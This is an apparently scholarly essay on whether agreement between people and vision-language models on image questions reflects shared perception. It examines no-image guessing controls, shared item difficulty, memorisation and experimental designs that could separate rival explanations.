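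## Can people and models agree without using the image?

A person asked the colour of the fire hydrant in a photograph can answer "red" without looking, and so can a model, and both will usually be right. If a test mixes questions like this with others that nobody can guess, human and model accuracy will be correlated across items even if neither uses the images.

### Shortcuts that need no image

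A shortcut is a cue that lets a person or model answer a test question correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Some shortcuts are in the image, such as a background that helps identify an object. Others do not require the image, and both people and models can use most of these.

The wording of a question may suggest its answer, as with the fire hydrant, and so may the options. QuizRank asks whether a statue is bronze, marble, iron or wood. Someone who knows that sculptors seldom use iron can rule it out and guess correctly one time in three instead of one in four.

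People and models can also answer from general knowledge of the subject. Ji and Adar give the example of the Gayer-Anderson cat, an Egyptian bronze statue with gold ornaments, and note that GPT-4o already has information about its material. This works only if the person or model can identify the subject, either from the question's wording or by recognising it in the picture.

Memorised images are mainly a risk for models, because their training data may include the test image with its caption, or even the test question with its answer, while few people will have seen either. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini-3-Pro no images and found that telling it the name of the test raised its accuracy on two tests. They suggest that the model had learned patterns from published training sets and leaked test questions.

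### How guessing produces a correlation

An item's guessability is the accuracy that people or models reach on it without the image. Suppose guessability correlates at 0.6 with human accuracy and at 0.7 with model accuracy, and nothing else links human and model accuracy. The two will then correlate at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, even with no shared perception.

Partial correlation estimates how much of a correlation remains after removing the straight-line effect of a third variable. With h for human accuracy, v for model accuracy and g for guessability, the formula is:

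partial r = (r_hv − r_hg × r_vg) / √((1 − r_hg²)(1 − r_vg²))

For an observed correlation of 0.61, this gives:

(0.61 − 0.42) / √(0.64 × 0.51) ≈ 0.33

The variance that human and model accuracy share falls from 37% to 11%. The guessability figures are invented, because Ji and Adar did not test people or models on their quizzes without the images.

The correction depends on how accurately guessability is measured. If half the variance in measured guessability were noise, its observed correlations with human and model accuracy would fall to 0.42 and 0.49, and the partial correlation would rise from 0.33 to 0.51. A researcher would then conclude that guessing explained little of the agreement.

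Partial correlation can also remove too much. A red hydrant is easier to guess than a yellow one, and it may also be easier to recognise as a hydrant. Some of the agreement removed as guessing could therefore come from perception.

### What models score without the image

In a no-image control, models answer the same questions without the image. Asadi and colleagues ran one on four commercial models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, using six tests of image and video understanding. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The figure for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests at the upper end.

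In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) report a very different result. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each of 540 images and instructed it to make the answers depend on careful inspection. The questions had no answer options. Without the images, six small open models answered only 1.5% to 9.4% of them correctly. On the original questions about the same images, the models scored 40% to 69% with the images and only 5% to 9% without them, so the design of the new questions cannot be the main reason for the low scores.

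In HumanVQA, where every item has two options, the 20 models scored 57% to 94% with the image and 49% to 60% without it.

The table compares one or two results from each study. The last column subtracts chance from both accuracies before dividing them.

| Model and test | Options | With image | Without image | Share of accuracy kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA (Asadi and colleagues) | 5 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
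| GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro (Asadi and colleagues) | 4 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 on HumanVQA (Kang and colleagues) | 2 | 87.0% | 59.6% | 69% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B on questions written from the image alone (Singla and colleagues) | None | 42.0% | 3.9% | 9% | 9% |

Much of the difference between the studies comes from lucky guesses. Without the image, GPT-4.1 kept 69% of its accuracy on HumanVQA, almost as much as GPT-5.1 kept on MicroVQA, a test about microscope images. Counting only accuracy above chance, GPT-4.1 kept less than half as much as GPT-5.1. One of the six tests in *Mirage* consists of yes/no questions. A model that is 80% accurate on such questions with the image would score 50% by guessing at random, which is 62.5% of its original accuracy.

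GPT-5.1 kept about half of its above-chance accuracy, so chance does not explain everything. Some medical questions describe the patient, and a model can often guess the diagnosis from the description and from how common each condition is. Singla and colleagues did not run their control on commercial models, which may have learned more than small open ones and may guess better.

### Designing the control

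The wording of the prompt affects how well a model does without the image. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images under two prompts. The first was the usual prompt, written as if the image were present. In the second, they told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three tests with the second prompt. A control that uses such a prompt may therefore underestimate how well a model can do without the image.

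One remedy is to remove guessable questions, but this can also remove useful ones. Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image, which removed about three quarters of the questions from three tests. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions by luck. Many of the discarded questions may therefore have needed the image.

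Kang and colleagues instead kept the full set and, for each model, repeated their analysis on the items it had missed without the image, which numbered between 317 and 498 of the 960. The main pattern did not change. The eleven strongest autoregressive models all still best matched people who viewed the images at their own pace, and all six dual encoders best matched people who only glimpsed them.

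They also repeated their shuffling test, this time shuffling each model's results only among items matched on both human difficulty and the model's result without the image. Seven of the 14 autoregressive models resembled guided searchers more closely than their shuffled results did, compared with nine when items were matched only on human difficulty.

This is good evidence that guessing does not produce the whole pattern, but it only covers which viewers a model resembles most and does not measure how much agreement remains. Some individual results also weakened. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the difference between its disagreement ratios for glimpses and guided search fell from 0.189 to 0.055 on the items it had missed without the image, and its best match changed from guided search to free viewing.

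### What people score without the image

In *VQA*, some of the earliest work on visual question answering, Antol, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) had three people answer questions without seeing the images. The participants did better than chance on yes/no questions, but the researchers concluded that common sense alone was not enough for the test as a whole.

In *Visual7W* (2015), five people guessed the answer to each multiple-choice question without the image, and five others answered with it. Without the image, the majority answer was right 35.3% of the time, about 10 points above chance, and 43.9% of the time on questions beginning with "why". With the image, it was right 93% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of question.

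Differences in guessing success between question types matter more for agreement than the average success rate does. If models, like people, guess "why" questions more successfully than others, a test that mixes question types will show a correlation between people and models even without the images.

People seem unable to guess the answers to some questions in current tests from the wording alone. On HumanVQA's V\* items, they did no better than chance after a glimpse of the image. On tests where they did better after a glimpse, it is unclear how much they saw and how much they guessed, because all four of HumanVQA's viewing conditions included the image.

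Ji and Adar took their concepts from a 2024 study by Silva and colleagues, who tested people on 470 questions about 94 Wikipedia subjects. Those questions covered visual features and general knowledge, such as when a tower was built. QuizRank generates its own quizzes, so results on the earlier questions would not show how well people can guess the answers to the new ones.

Another way to look for guessing is to test whether a question's text predicts how many people will answer it correctly. In *Using Vision + Language Models to Predict Item Difficulty*, GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, estimated this for chart questions. Its estimates were least accurate when it was given only the text and most accurate when it was given both the text and the chart.

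This suggests that the difficulty of a chart question depends on more than its wording, but the study gives no simple baseline. If human accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, predicting 0.5 for every question would give an average error of 0.25, lower than the model's error from the text alone (0.34) or the chart alone (0.28). The model's estimates could also be in roughly the right order but too high or too low, so a correlation between the text-only estimates and human accuracy would be more informative about guessing.

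### Why both sides need the control

Without seeing the images, a model can sometimes guess answers better than people can. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) found that people answered 7.86% of one set of questions correctly without the images. A model that had learned from similar questions, also without images, answered 17.15% correctly, close to the 19.43% of the best model that used them.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it outscored all the commercial models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not studied thousands of the test's questions, so they could not have used the same patterns in the text.

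A shortcut that only the model can use does not create agreement with people, and it can hide agreement that exists. Suppose the model's no-image accuracy has a correlation of 0.7 with its accuracy when it sees the image, but only 0.2 with human accuracy. Controlling for no-image accuracy then raises the correlation between human and model accuracy from 0.61 to 0.67. Guessing inflates agreement through items that people and the model can both guess, so a high no-image score for the model is not enough to show inflation.

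Researchers can find those items by testing both people and the model without the images and comparing the results item by item. To correct the agreement for guessing, they can predict human accuracy with the image from both sets of no-image accuracies, do the same for the model, and correlate the errors of the two predictions. If they use no-image accuracies from only people or only the model, some of the other's guessing remains in the correlation.

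### How well do QuizRank's safeguards work?

Ji and Adar tried to keep GPT-4o from answering with information from outside the image. They left the subject's name out of the questions and told the model to use only what is visible, explain its reasoning, and decline to answer where necessary. While developing the system, they found no case of the model using outside information in its reasoning.

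Other studies give reasons to doubt all three instructions to GPT-4o. Asadi and colleagues asked models about images that did not exist. Adding the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data" made nearly all the models more likely to describe the missing image with confidence. The researchers also saw no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions models wrote with and without an image, so reading a model's explanation is a weak check. In *Seeing without Looking*, six of seven open models never chose an "unknown" option when they had no image, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time.

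GPT-4o sometimes declines to answer. In the worked example about Indian pastries, it did not name the filling when shown the picture of gujia. But when shown the picture of chandrakala, it correctly chose khoa, a form of thickened milk. It had described that pastry as enclosed in answer to another question, so it probably relied on general knowledge of such sweets.

To test directly for memorised images, Ji and Adar compared GPT-4o's scores on two pictures for each of eight concepts, one uploaded to Wikimedia Commons before August 2019 and the other after August 2024. The version they tested had training data up to October 2023, so it had probably seen only the older pictures. It scored the same on both pictures for four concepts, one question higher on the newer picture for three, and one question higher on the older picture for one.

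This is reasonable evidence against a large effect. Scores averaged a quarter of a question higher on the newer pictures, with a rough 95% interval from 0.8 questions in favor of the newer pictures to 0.3 in favor of the older ones. On a five-question quiz, 0.3 questions is about 7 percentage points. A recent upload could still be an older photograph that was already elsewhere on the web, which would make the test less sensitive.

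The test cannot detect the use of general knowledge, because both pictures show the same subject. If GPT-4o recognises the Gayer-Anderson cat in either picture, it can answer from general knowledge that the statue is bronze.

The lower scores on distractor images show that the answers do not depend only on the text, but these scores do not rule out recognition. They also do not show how many questions GPT-4o or people could guess from the text alone, because a wrong picture can mislead as well as remove information. For example, someone who would guess "half-moon" with no picture will choose "round" after seeing a chandrakala.

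Ji and Adar are less concerned about hints in the questions, because all the images of a concept share one quiz and hints should not change how the images rank. This is a good defence of the ranking, but if hints let viewers guess two questions out of five, only the other three can show which image is more helpful.

The defence does not cover the correlation of 0.61, because some of the 40 quizzes may be easier to guess than others, for both people and GPT-4o. Guessability cannot explain differences between images of the same concept, which limits its effect. For guessability to correlate at 0.6 with the human scores and 0.7 with the model's, differences between concepts would have to make up at least 36% of the variance in the human scores and 49% in the model's. Anyone with the scores for each image could check this.

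A no-image control for QuizRank would need only one set of answers per quiz, instead of one per image. If each person took five quizzes, 80 people could provide ten attempts at each of the 40 quizzes. GPT-4o would have to take the quizzes without the option to decline, since otherwise it could score zero by following its instructions.

The same people could not retake the quizzes with the subject's name but still no picture, because they would remember the questions. A separate group of 80 could take this version. If GPT-4o scored as well from the name alone as it does from the picture, it might be using the picture for little more than identifying the subject.

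## If both use the image, do they use the same information in it?

A no-image control can show that people and a model both need the picture, but not that they use the same information in it. One viewer might judge that a statue is bronze from its colour and another from how its surface reflects light. If the photograph is too dark, both may get the answer wrong.

### How different processes can lead to the same errors

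Some items are hard for almost any viewer because the image is blurred, the target is tiny, the scene is cluttered, or more than one answer seems reasonable. This shared difficulty can produce agreement between viewers who have little else in common.

Suppose a person identifies birds by the shape of the beak, and a model by the colour of the feathers. Half the photographs are sharp and half are blurred. Both are right 95% of the time on the sharp ones and 55% on the blurred ones, and their errors within each half are unrelated. They would agree on 70.5% of the items. Two unrelated sets of answers with the same overall accuracy of 75% would agree on 62.5%, so kappa would be 0.21. If many such people and many runs of the model answered each item, the correlation between human and model accuracy across items would be 1. A reader couldn't tell from either figure that the person and the model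 were using different parts of the bird.

A person and a model can also both rely on the same coarse cue. Suppose a test asks whether the vehicle in each of 100 photographs is a boat or a car. Ninety photographs show boats on water or cars on roads, and ten show boats on trailers or cars on ferries. If the person and the model both answer from the surroundings, they will miss the same ten items and kappa will be 1, even though neither used the appearance of the vehicle itself.

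### Does the overlap survive when difficulty is held constant?

Kang and colleagues tested whether shared difficulty explains which people each model resembles. For each model, they took its disagreement ratio with people who only glimpsed the image and subtracted its ratio with people who searched it. A positive result means the model's errors overlap more with the searchers'. A result of 0.05 corresponds to only about 5 to 20 disagreements among the 960 items.

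They then applied their shuffling test, which swaps a model's right and wrong results only between items of similar human difficulty. If the real result falls outside the range that contains 95% of 1,000 shuffled results, accuracy and broad difficulty are unlikely to explain it.

The shuffled results were negative on average for every model, so accuracy and difficulty alone make a model look more like someone who glimpsed the image. Nine of the 14 autoregressive models, including all the strongest, resembled searchers more than expected from the shuffled results. Five of the six dual encoders stayed within the expected range, and the sixth, CoCa, resembled glimpsers more than expected.

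This is good evidence that the strongest autoregressive models' overlap with searchers is not due only to their accuracy. But it does not show that these models search an image as a person does. A small sign at the edge of a photograph is hard to read in a glimpse because there is no time to look directly at it. A model that processes the whole photograph in fine detail could read the sign without searching for it. Consistent with this explanation, the strong models' overlap with searchers was clearest on tests such as V\* and MME-RealWorld, where the answer often depends on a small detail. The researchers found no such overlap on SugarCrepe, NegBench or Winoground, which depend more on understanding the wording.

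The shuffling test can also miss real similarity. In the example of boats and cars, everyone who relies on the surroundings would fail the same ten items and pass the rest. Shuffling the model's results within each group would change nothing, so all the agreement would seem to come from difficulty, even though the person and the model use the same cue.

Support is weaker in the 16 pairs of models that Kang and colleagues matched for accuracy, with 620 to 815 items per pair. The autoregressive model leaned towards searchers and the dual encoder towards glimpsers in only eight pairs.

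The researchers also matched accuracies in the other direction, removing items that a weaker autoregressive model had missed until it was as accurate as the stronger Qwen2.5-7B. On the full set, LLaVA-1.5-7B best matched people who glimpsed the image, but on the reduced set it best matched searchers in 19 of 20 random versions of the procedure. Its answers had not changed, so a model's best match can depend heavily on which items researchers include.

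### Changing what the model receives

Researchers can also test what information a model uses by changing its input or how it processes the image. Kang and colleagues reduced the detail available to Qwen2.5-7B by dividing each image into 16 pieces, called visual tokens, instead of 1,280. The model's accuracy fell from 88% to 76%, and the group it matched best changed from searchers to people who viewed the image freely before learning the question. The best match for LLaMA3.2-11B changed in the same way when its input fell from four image tiles to one, although its accuracy fell by only two points.

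These results suggest that fine detail contributes to the models' resemblance to searchers, but lower resolution also reduced accuracy, and that drop could have caused the change in resemblance. Running the shuffling test on the low-resolution answers would help separate the two explanations. Neither model came to resemble glimpsers most, so giving a model less detail is not the same as giving a person less time.

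The researchers also compared models that share a visual encoder. A version of CLIP, a dual encoder, best matched glimpsers. LLaVA-1.5-13B uses the same encoder but passes its output to a language model along with the question, and it best matched searchers. This fits the idea that models resemble searchers because they process the image and the question together.

The smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B uses that encoder too, but it best matched people who saw the image only briefly, as did two autoregressive models built on another encoder, SigLIP. Even for LLaVA-1.5-13B, searchers were the best match in only 63% of resampled sets of items. The models also differ in size and training, so Kang and colleagues call the comparison suggestive.

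A more direct approach is to compare where people look with which parts of an image affect a model's answer. Kang and colleagues recorded 20 people's gaze with a webcam and hid random parts of the images from the models. In their examples, people who knew the question looked at a smaller area, and two autoregressive models depended on smaller areas than two dual encoders did. But they measured only how spread out these areas were, not whether people's and models' areas overlapped, so a model that relied on a small patch in the wrong corner would get the same score as one that relied on an equally small patch in the right place. Among 11 models, only two Qwen models relied on noticeably more concentrated areas, and the others showed no clear difference between types.

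Kang and colleagues describe their results as similarities in which items people and models miss, and explicitly decline to infer shared mechanisms.

### Can models predict people equally well for different reasons?

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* examines this problem using ratings of how authentic AI-generated images look. The researchers added a small component to each of six pretrained image-recognition networks, none of them vision-language models. They trained only this component, ten times per network, to predict the average ratings that 25 people gave to 1,367 images.

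The networks' correlations with people ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, against a noise ceiling of 0.82. But people's authenticity ratings also had a correlation of 0.84 with their ratings of image quality, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by detecting blur and other flaws. The researchers used partial correlation to remove the effect of quality:

| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | Correlation after removing quality |
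|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

VGG19 predicted the authenticity ratings better than EfficientNetB3, but it did so almost entirely by tracking quality. EfficientNetB3 also picked up something specific to authenticity. Choosing the model that correlates better with people would therefore mean choosing VGG19, even though it had learned less about authenticity.

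It is uncertain how far these ratings can separate authenticity from quality. If the noise in the two sets of ratings were independent, their reliabilities (0.67 and 0.76) would limit the correlation between them to about 0.71. The actual correlation is 0.84, which suggests that individual people's reactions to an image affected both ratings.

The researchers also made heatmaps showing which parts of each image influenced each network's prediction. Grad-CAM makes these maps from the network's internal activity, while LIME and pixel masking hide parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes. When the same network was trained repeatedly, its Grad-CAM maps had average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. Correlations between different networks were much lower. With pixel masking, they were close to zero on average, except between the two VGG networks (0.35).

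Networks that predict people similarly well therefore seem to rely on different parts of the image, so they cannot all be using the parts that people use. The heatmaps are imperfect evidence, though, because LIME approximates the network with a simpler model, and that approximation was only moderately accurate. The study also compared the heatmaps only with each other, so it does not show which network, if any, uses the same cues as people.

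Averaging the predictions of all the networks gives further evidence that they use different information from one another. The average had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings. Averaging many versions of the best single network would also reduce noise, but a rough calculation from the published reliabilities suggests that it would reach only about 0.67. The difference probably comes from combining information that different networks picked up.

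### Separating seeing from reasoning

Two viewers can also get the same item wrong at different stages. One may fail to see a ball in a video, while the other sees it but wrongly predicts where it will land. Right-or-wrong scoring counts this as a shared error.

Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, used paired questions to separate these stages. Their full test has 8,000 questions about videos of everyday actions and movements. People averaged 90.6%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of 27 models, scored 57.3%. For 200 questions, the researchers wrote a simpler control question about something a viewer must see to answer the original, such as whether an object is present or what action is taking place. The models received the same 16 video frames for both questions.

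Six of the seven models answered 70.5% to 86.0% of the control questions correctly, 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points higher than their scores on the original questions. Each of these six models therefore identified the necessary element but still got the original question wrong on at least 65 of the 200 questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, scored about the same on both (40.5% and 38.0%), so recognising what was in the video may have been a major obstacle for it.

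Each control covers only one element, so a correct control answer does not show that a model saw everything it needed. But people who classified 300 errors by three models attributed only about 12% to perception or recognition. More common problems included losing track of where things were over time (29%) and confusing one viewpoint with another (24%).

Gu and colleagues do not report human answers to the control questions. With those answers, a researcher could separate items on which both people and models missed the visual element from items on which both saw it but drew the wrong conclusion. Agreement within each set of items would be more informative about shared processing than agreement on the original questions alone.

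### What can behaviour reveal about mechanism?

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues that accurate predictions of human responses are weak evidence that a network sees as people do. Their example is a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time shown on a mechanical one although the two work quite differently.

They mainly criticise what they call prediction-based experiments. In these, researchers show people and networks images that differ in shape, colour, texture, size and background at once, then calculate an overall similarity score. The score cannot show which feature produced the agreement. Objects with different shapes often have different textures too, so a network that uses texture can predict the responses of people who use shape.

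In the paper's simulations, researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, and the position of the patches revealed what kind of object each photograph showed. A network learned to classify the photographs from the patches. When the researchers arranged the patches to match the pattern of differences in monkeys' brain responses, the network's similarity to the monkeys approached that of a network trained on ordinary photographs. This similarity score was based on brain activity rather than answers, but comparing answers has the same weakness if a useful cue and a misleading one vary together.

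Several replies appeared in 2023. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, in *Let's move forward*, defend shared tests of how closely models match brains and behaviour. They object that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model, and propose adding more comparisons with people to the existing tests. Golan, Taylor and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, point out that networks perform visual tasks and make predictions for any image, which psychological theories usually do not. A particular network can therefore fail clearly, and researchers can learn from the failure.

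Others accept much of the criticism. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) agree that networks often match human accuracy using different strategies, and report that the problem is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) take a middle position and argue that a good model should both predict behaviour and help to explain it. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in the review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, say that matching people's errors on individual images is a much stricter requirement than matching their accuracy. They judge the networks of the time promising but not yet able to meet the standard.

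Most of this dispute concerns older image classifiers, but the main argument applies equally to vision-language models. QuizRank's images also differ in many ways at once, so its correlation of 0.61 cannot show which visual features both GPT-4o and people use.

A mismatch can be informative even when a match is not. If a model processes images as people do, it should make similar errors under similar conditions, so a large mismatch counts against the theory that it does. A researcher first has to rule out simpler causes, such as noise, unequal image resolution, or the method used to turn the model's output into an answer. A match supports the theory only to the extent that other plausible theories would have predicted less agreement.

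Success on a task is also weak evidence about how a system performs it. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, re-examined a visual reasoning task that earlier researchers thought might require feedback, where later stages of processing influence earlier ones. They found that the task might not require it. If so, a system's success doesn't show that it uses feedback, even if people do.

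### Is a cue that people also use still a shortcut?

Bowers and colleagues describe the shortcuts networks use as cues "that humans never rely on", such as a single, barely visible pixel. By that standard, using water to recognise a boat might not be a shortcut, since people also use an object's surroundings to recognise it.

It is more useful to judge whether a cue is a shortcut by what the test is meant to measure. If a test is meant to show whether a viewer can recognise a boat anywhere, answering "boat" because the photograph shows water is a shortcut for people and models alike. Comparing the model with people could hide this problem if both rely on the water, because both would fail on the same unusual photographs, such as a boat on land.

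The shared cue is an advantage if the goal is to predict people's answers. A chart designer who wants to know how many readers a steep-looking line will mislead needs a model that responds to the steepness in the same way.

### More decisive tests

The most direct test is to change one visual feature, keep everything else the same, and see whether people's answers and the model's change in the same way. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021) did this with two kinds of visual noise. In white noise, each pixel varies independently, so it looks like fine static, while in spatially correlated noise, neighbouring pixels vary together, so it looks more like blotches.

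Standard networks were more sensitive than people to white noise and less sensitive to correlated noise. Both kinds of noise make pictures harder to recognise, so a test that mixed them could have found agreement simply because people and networks both do worse on noisy pictures, and missed this difference. Networks trained on noisy images matched people better and could predict how much noise people would tolerate in individual images.

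A researcher could apply the same method to charts. People may overestimate differences between bars when the vertical axis does not start at zero. The researcher could make two versions of each of 40 bar charts, one with an axis that starts at zero and one with a shortened axis, and ask people and the model which of several options best describes the difference between the bars. If both judge by the length of the bars, both should do worse with the shortened axis, especially on charts where it exaggerates the difference most. A model that reads the numbers on the axis should be much less affected.

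Different people should see the two versions of each chart, so that nobody remembers the first answer. With ten people per version and an accuracy of about 50%, the standard error of the measured change would be 22 percentage points for a single chart and about 3.5 points for the average over all 40 charts. Ten people per version would be enough to detect a moderate overall effect, but not to compare individual charts.

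Even if people and a model respond alike to a controlled change, they may not share a mechanism. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, people and networks responded alike when researchers changed the energy of the images, roughly the strength of the visual signal. The paper acknowledges that the images themselves, rather than how the networks work, may have caused the similarity. Matching responses to several different changes would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism.

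Another approach is to choose items on which rival explanations predict different answers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-4o judges a statue's material from its surface or recognises the statue and remembers the material:

| Picture | Answer if the model judges by the surface | Answer if the model remembers the statue |
|---|---|---|
| A famous bronze statue | Bronze | Bronze |
| The same picture, edited to make the statue look like marble | Marble | Bronze |

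Testing the model on the edited picture can distinguish the two explanations, which repeated tests on the original cannot do. The researcher should record which option the model chooses, because right-or-wrong scoring would count "marble" as a mistake. Another edit that leaves the statue looking bronze would show whether editing alone affects the answer.

*Controversial stimuli* (2019) uses this approach to compare models with each other. The researchers generated images that two models classified differently, so any answer a person gives about such an image must count against at least one of the models. Ordinary images are often much less useful. Models disagreed little or not at all on a random sample of 50 handwritten digits from a standard test.

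In QuizRank, GPT-4o and LLaMA-4-Scout had almost identical correlations with people, and they ranked the four images in the same order for 26 of the 40 concepts. More human answers about those 26 could not show which model's rankings are closer to people's. It would be better to collect answers about the other 14. Agreement on those 14 would not be typical of the whole set, so researchers should use it only to choose between the two models.

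Researchers can also look for images that people consistently get wrong. *Distinguishing mirror from glass* studied how people tell mirrored objects from glass ones, using a set that included such images. Many networks were more accurate than people, so accuracy was a poor guide to which networks resembled people. Even the network that best reproduced human answers matched the average person less closely than individual people did.

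A very simple model is a useful baseline for all these tests. *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008) reported that a basic model of early visual processing that should have done badly outperformed the leading recognition systems on a popular set of natural photographs. In a comparison with people, such a baseline could predict each item's difficulty from blur, target size and clutter. If its predictions match human accuracy as closely as a vision-language model's results do, shared difficulty is enough to explain that level of agreement.
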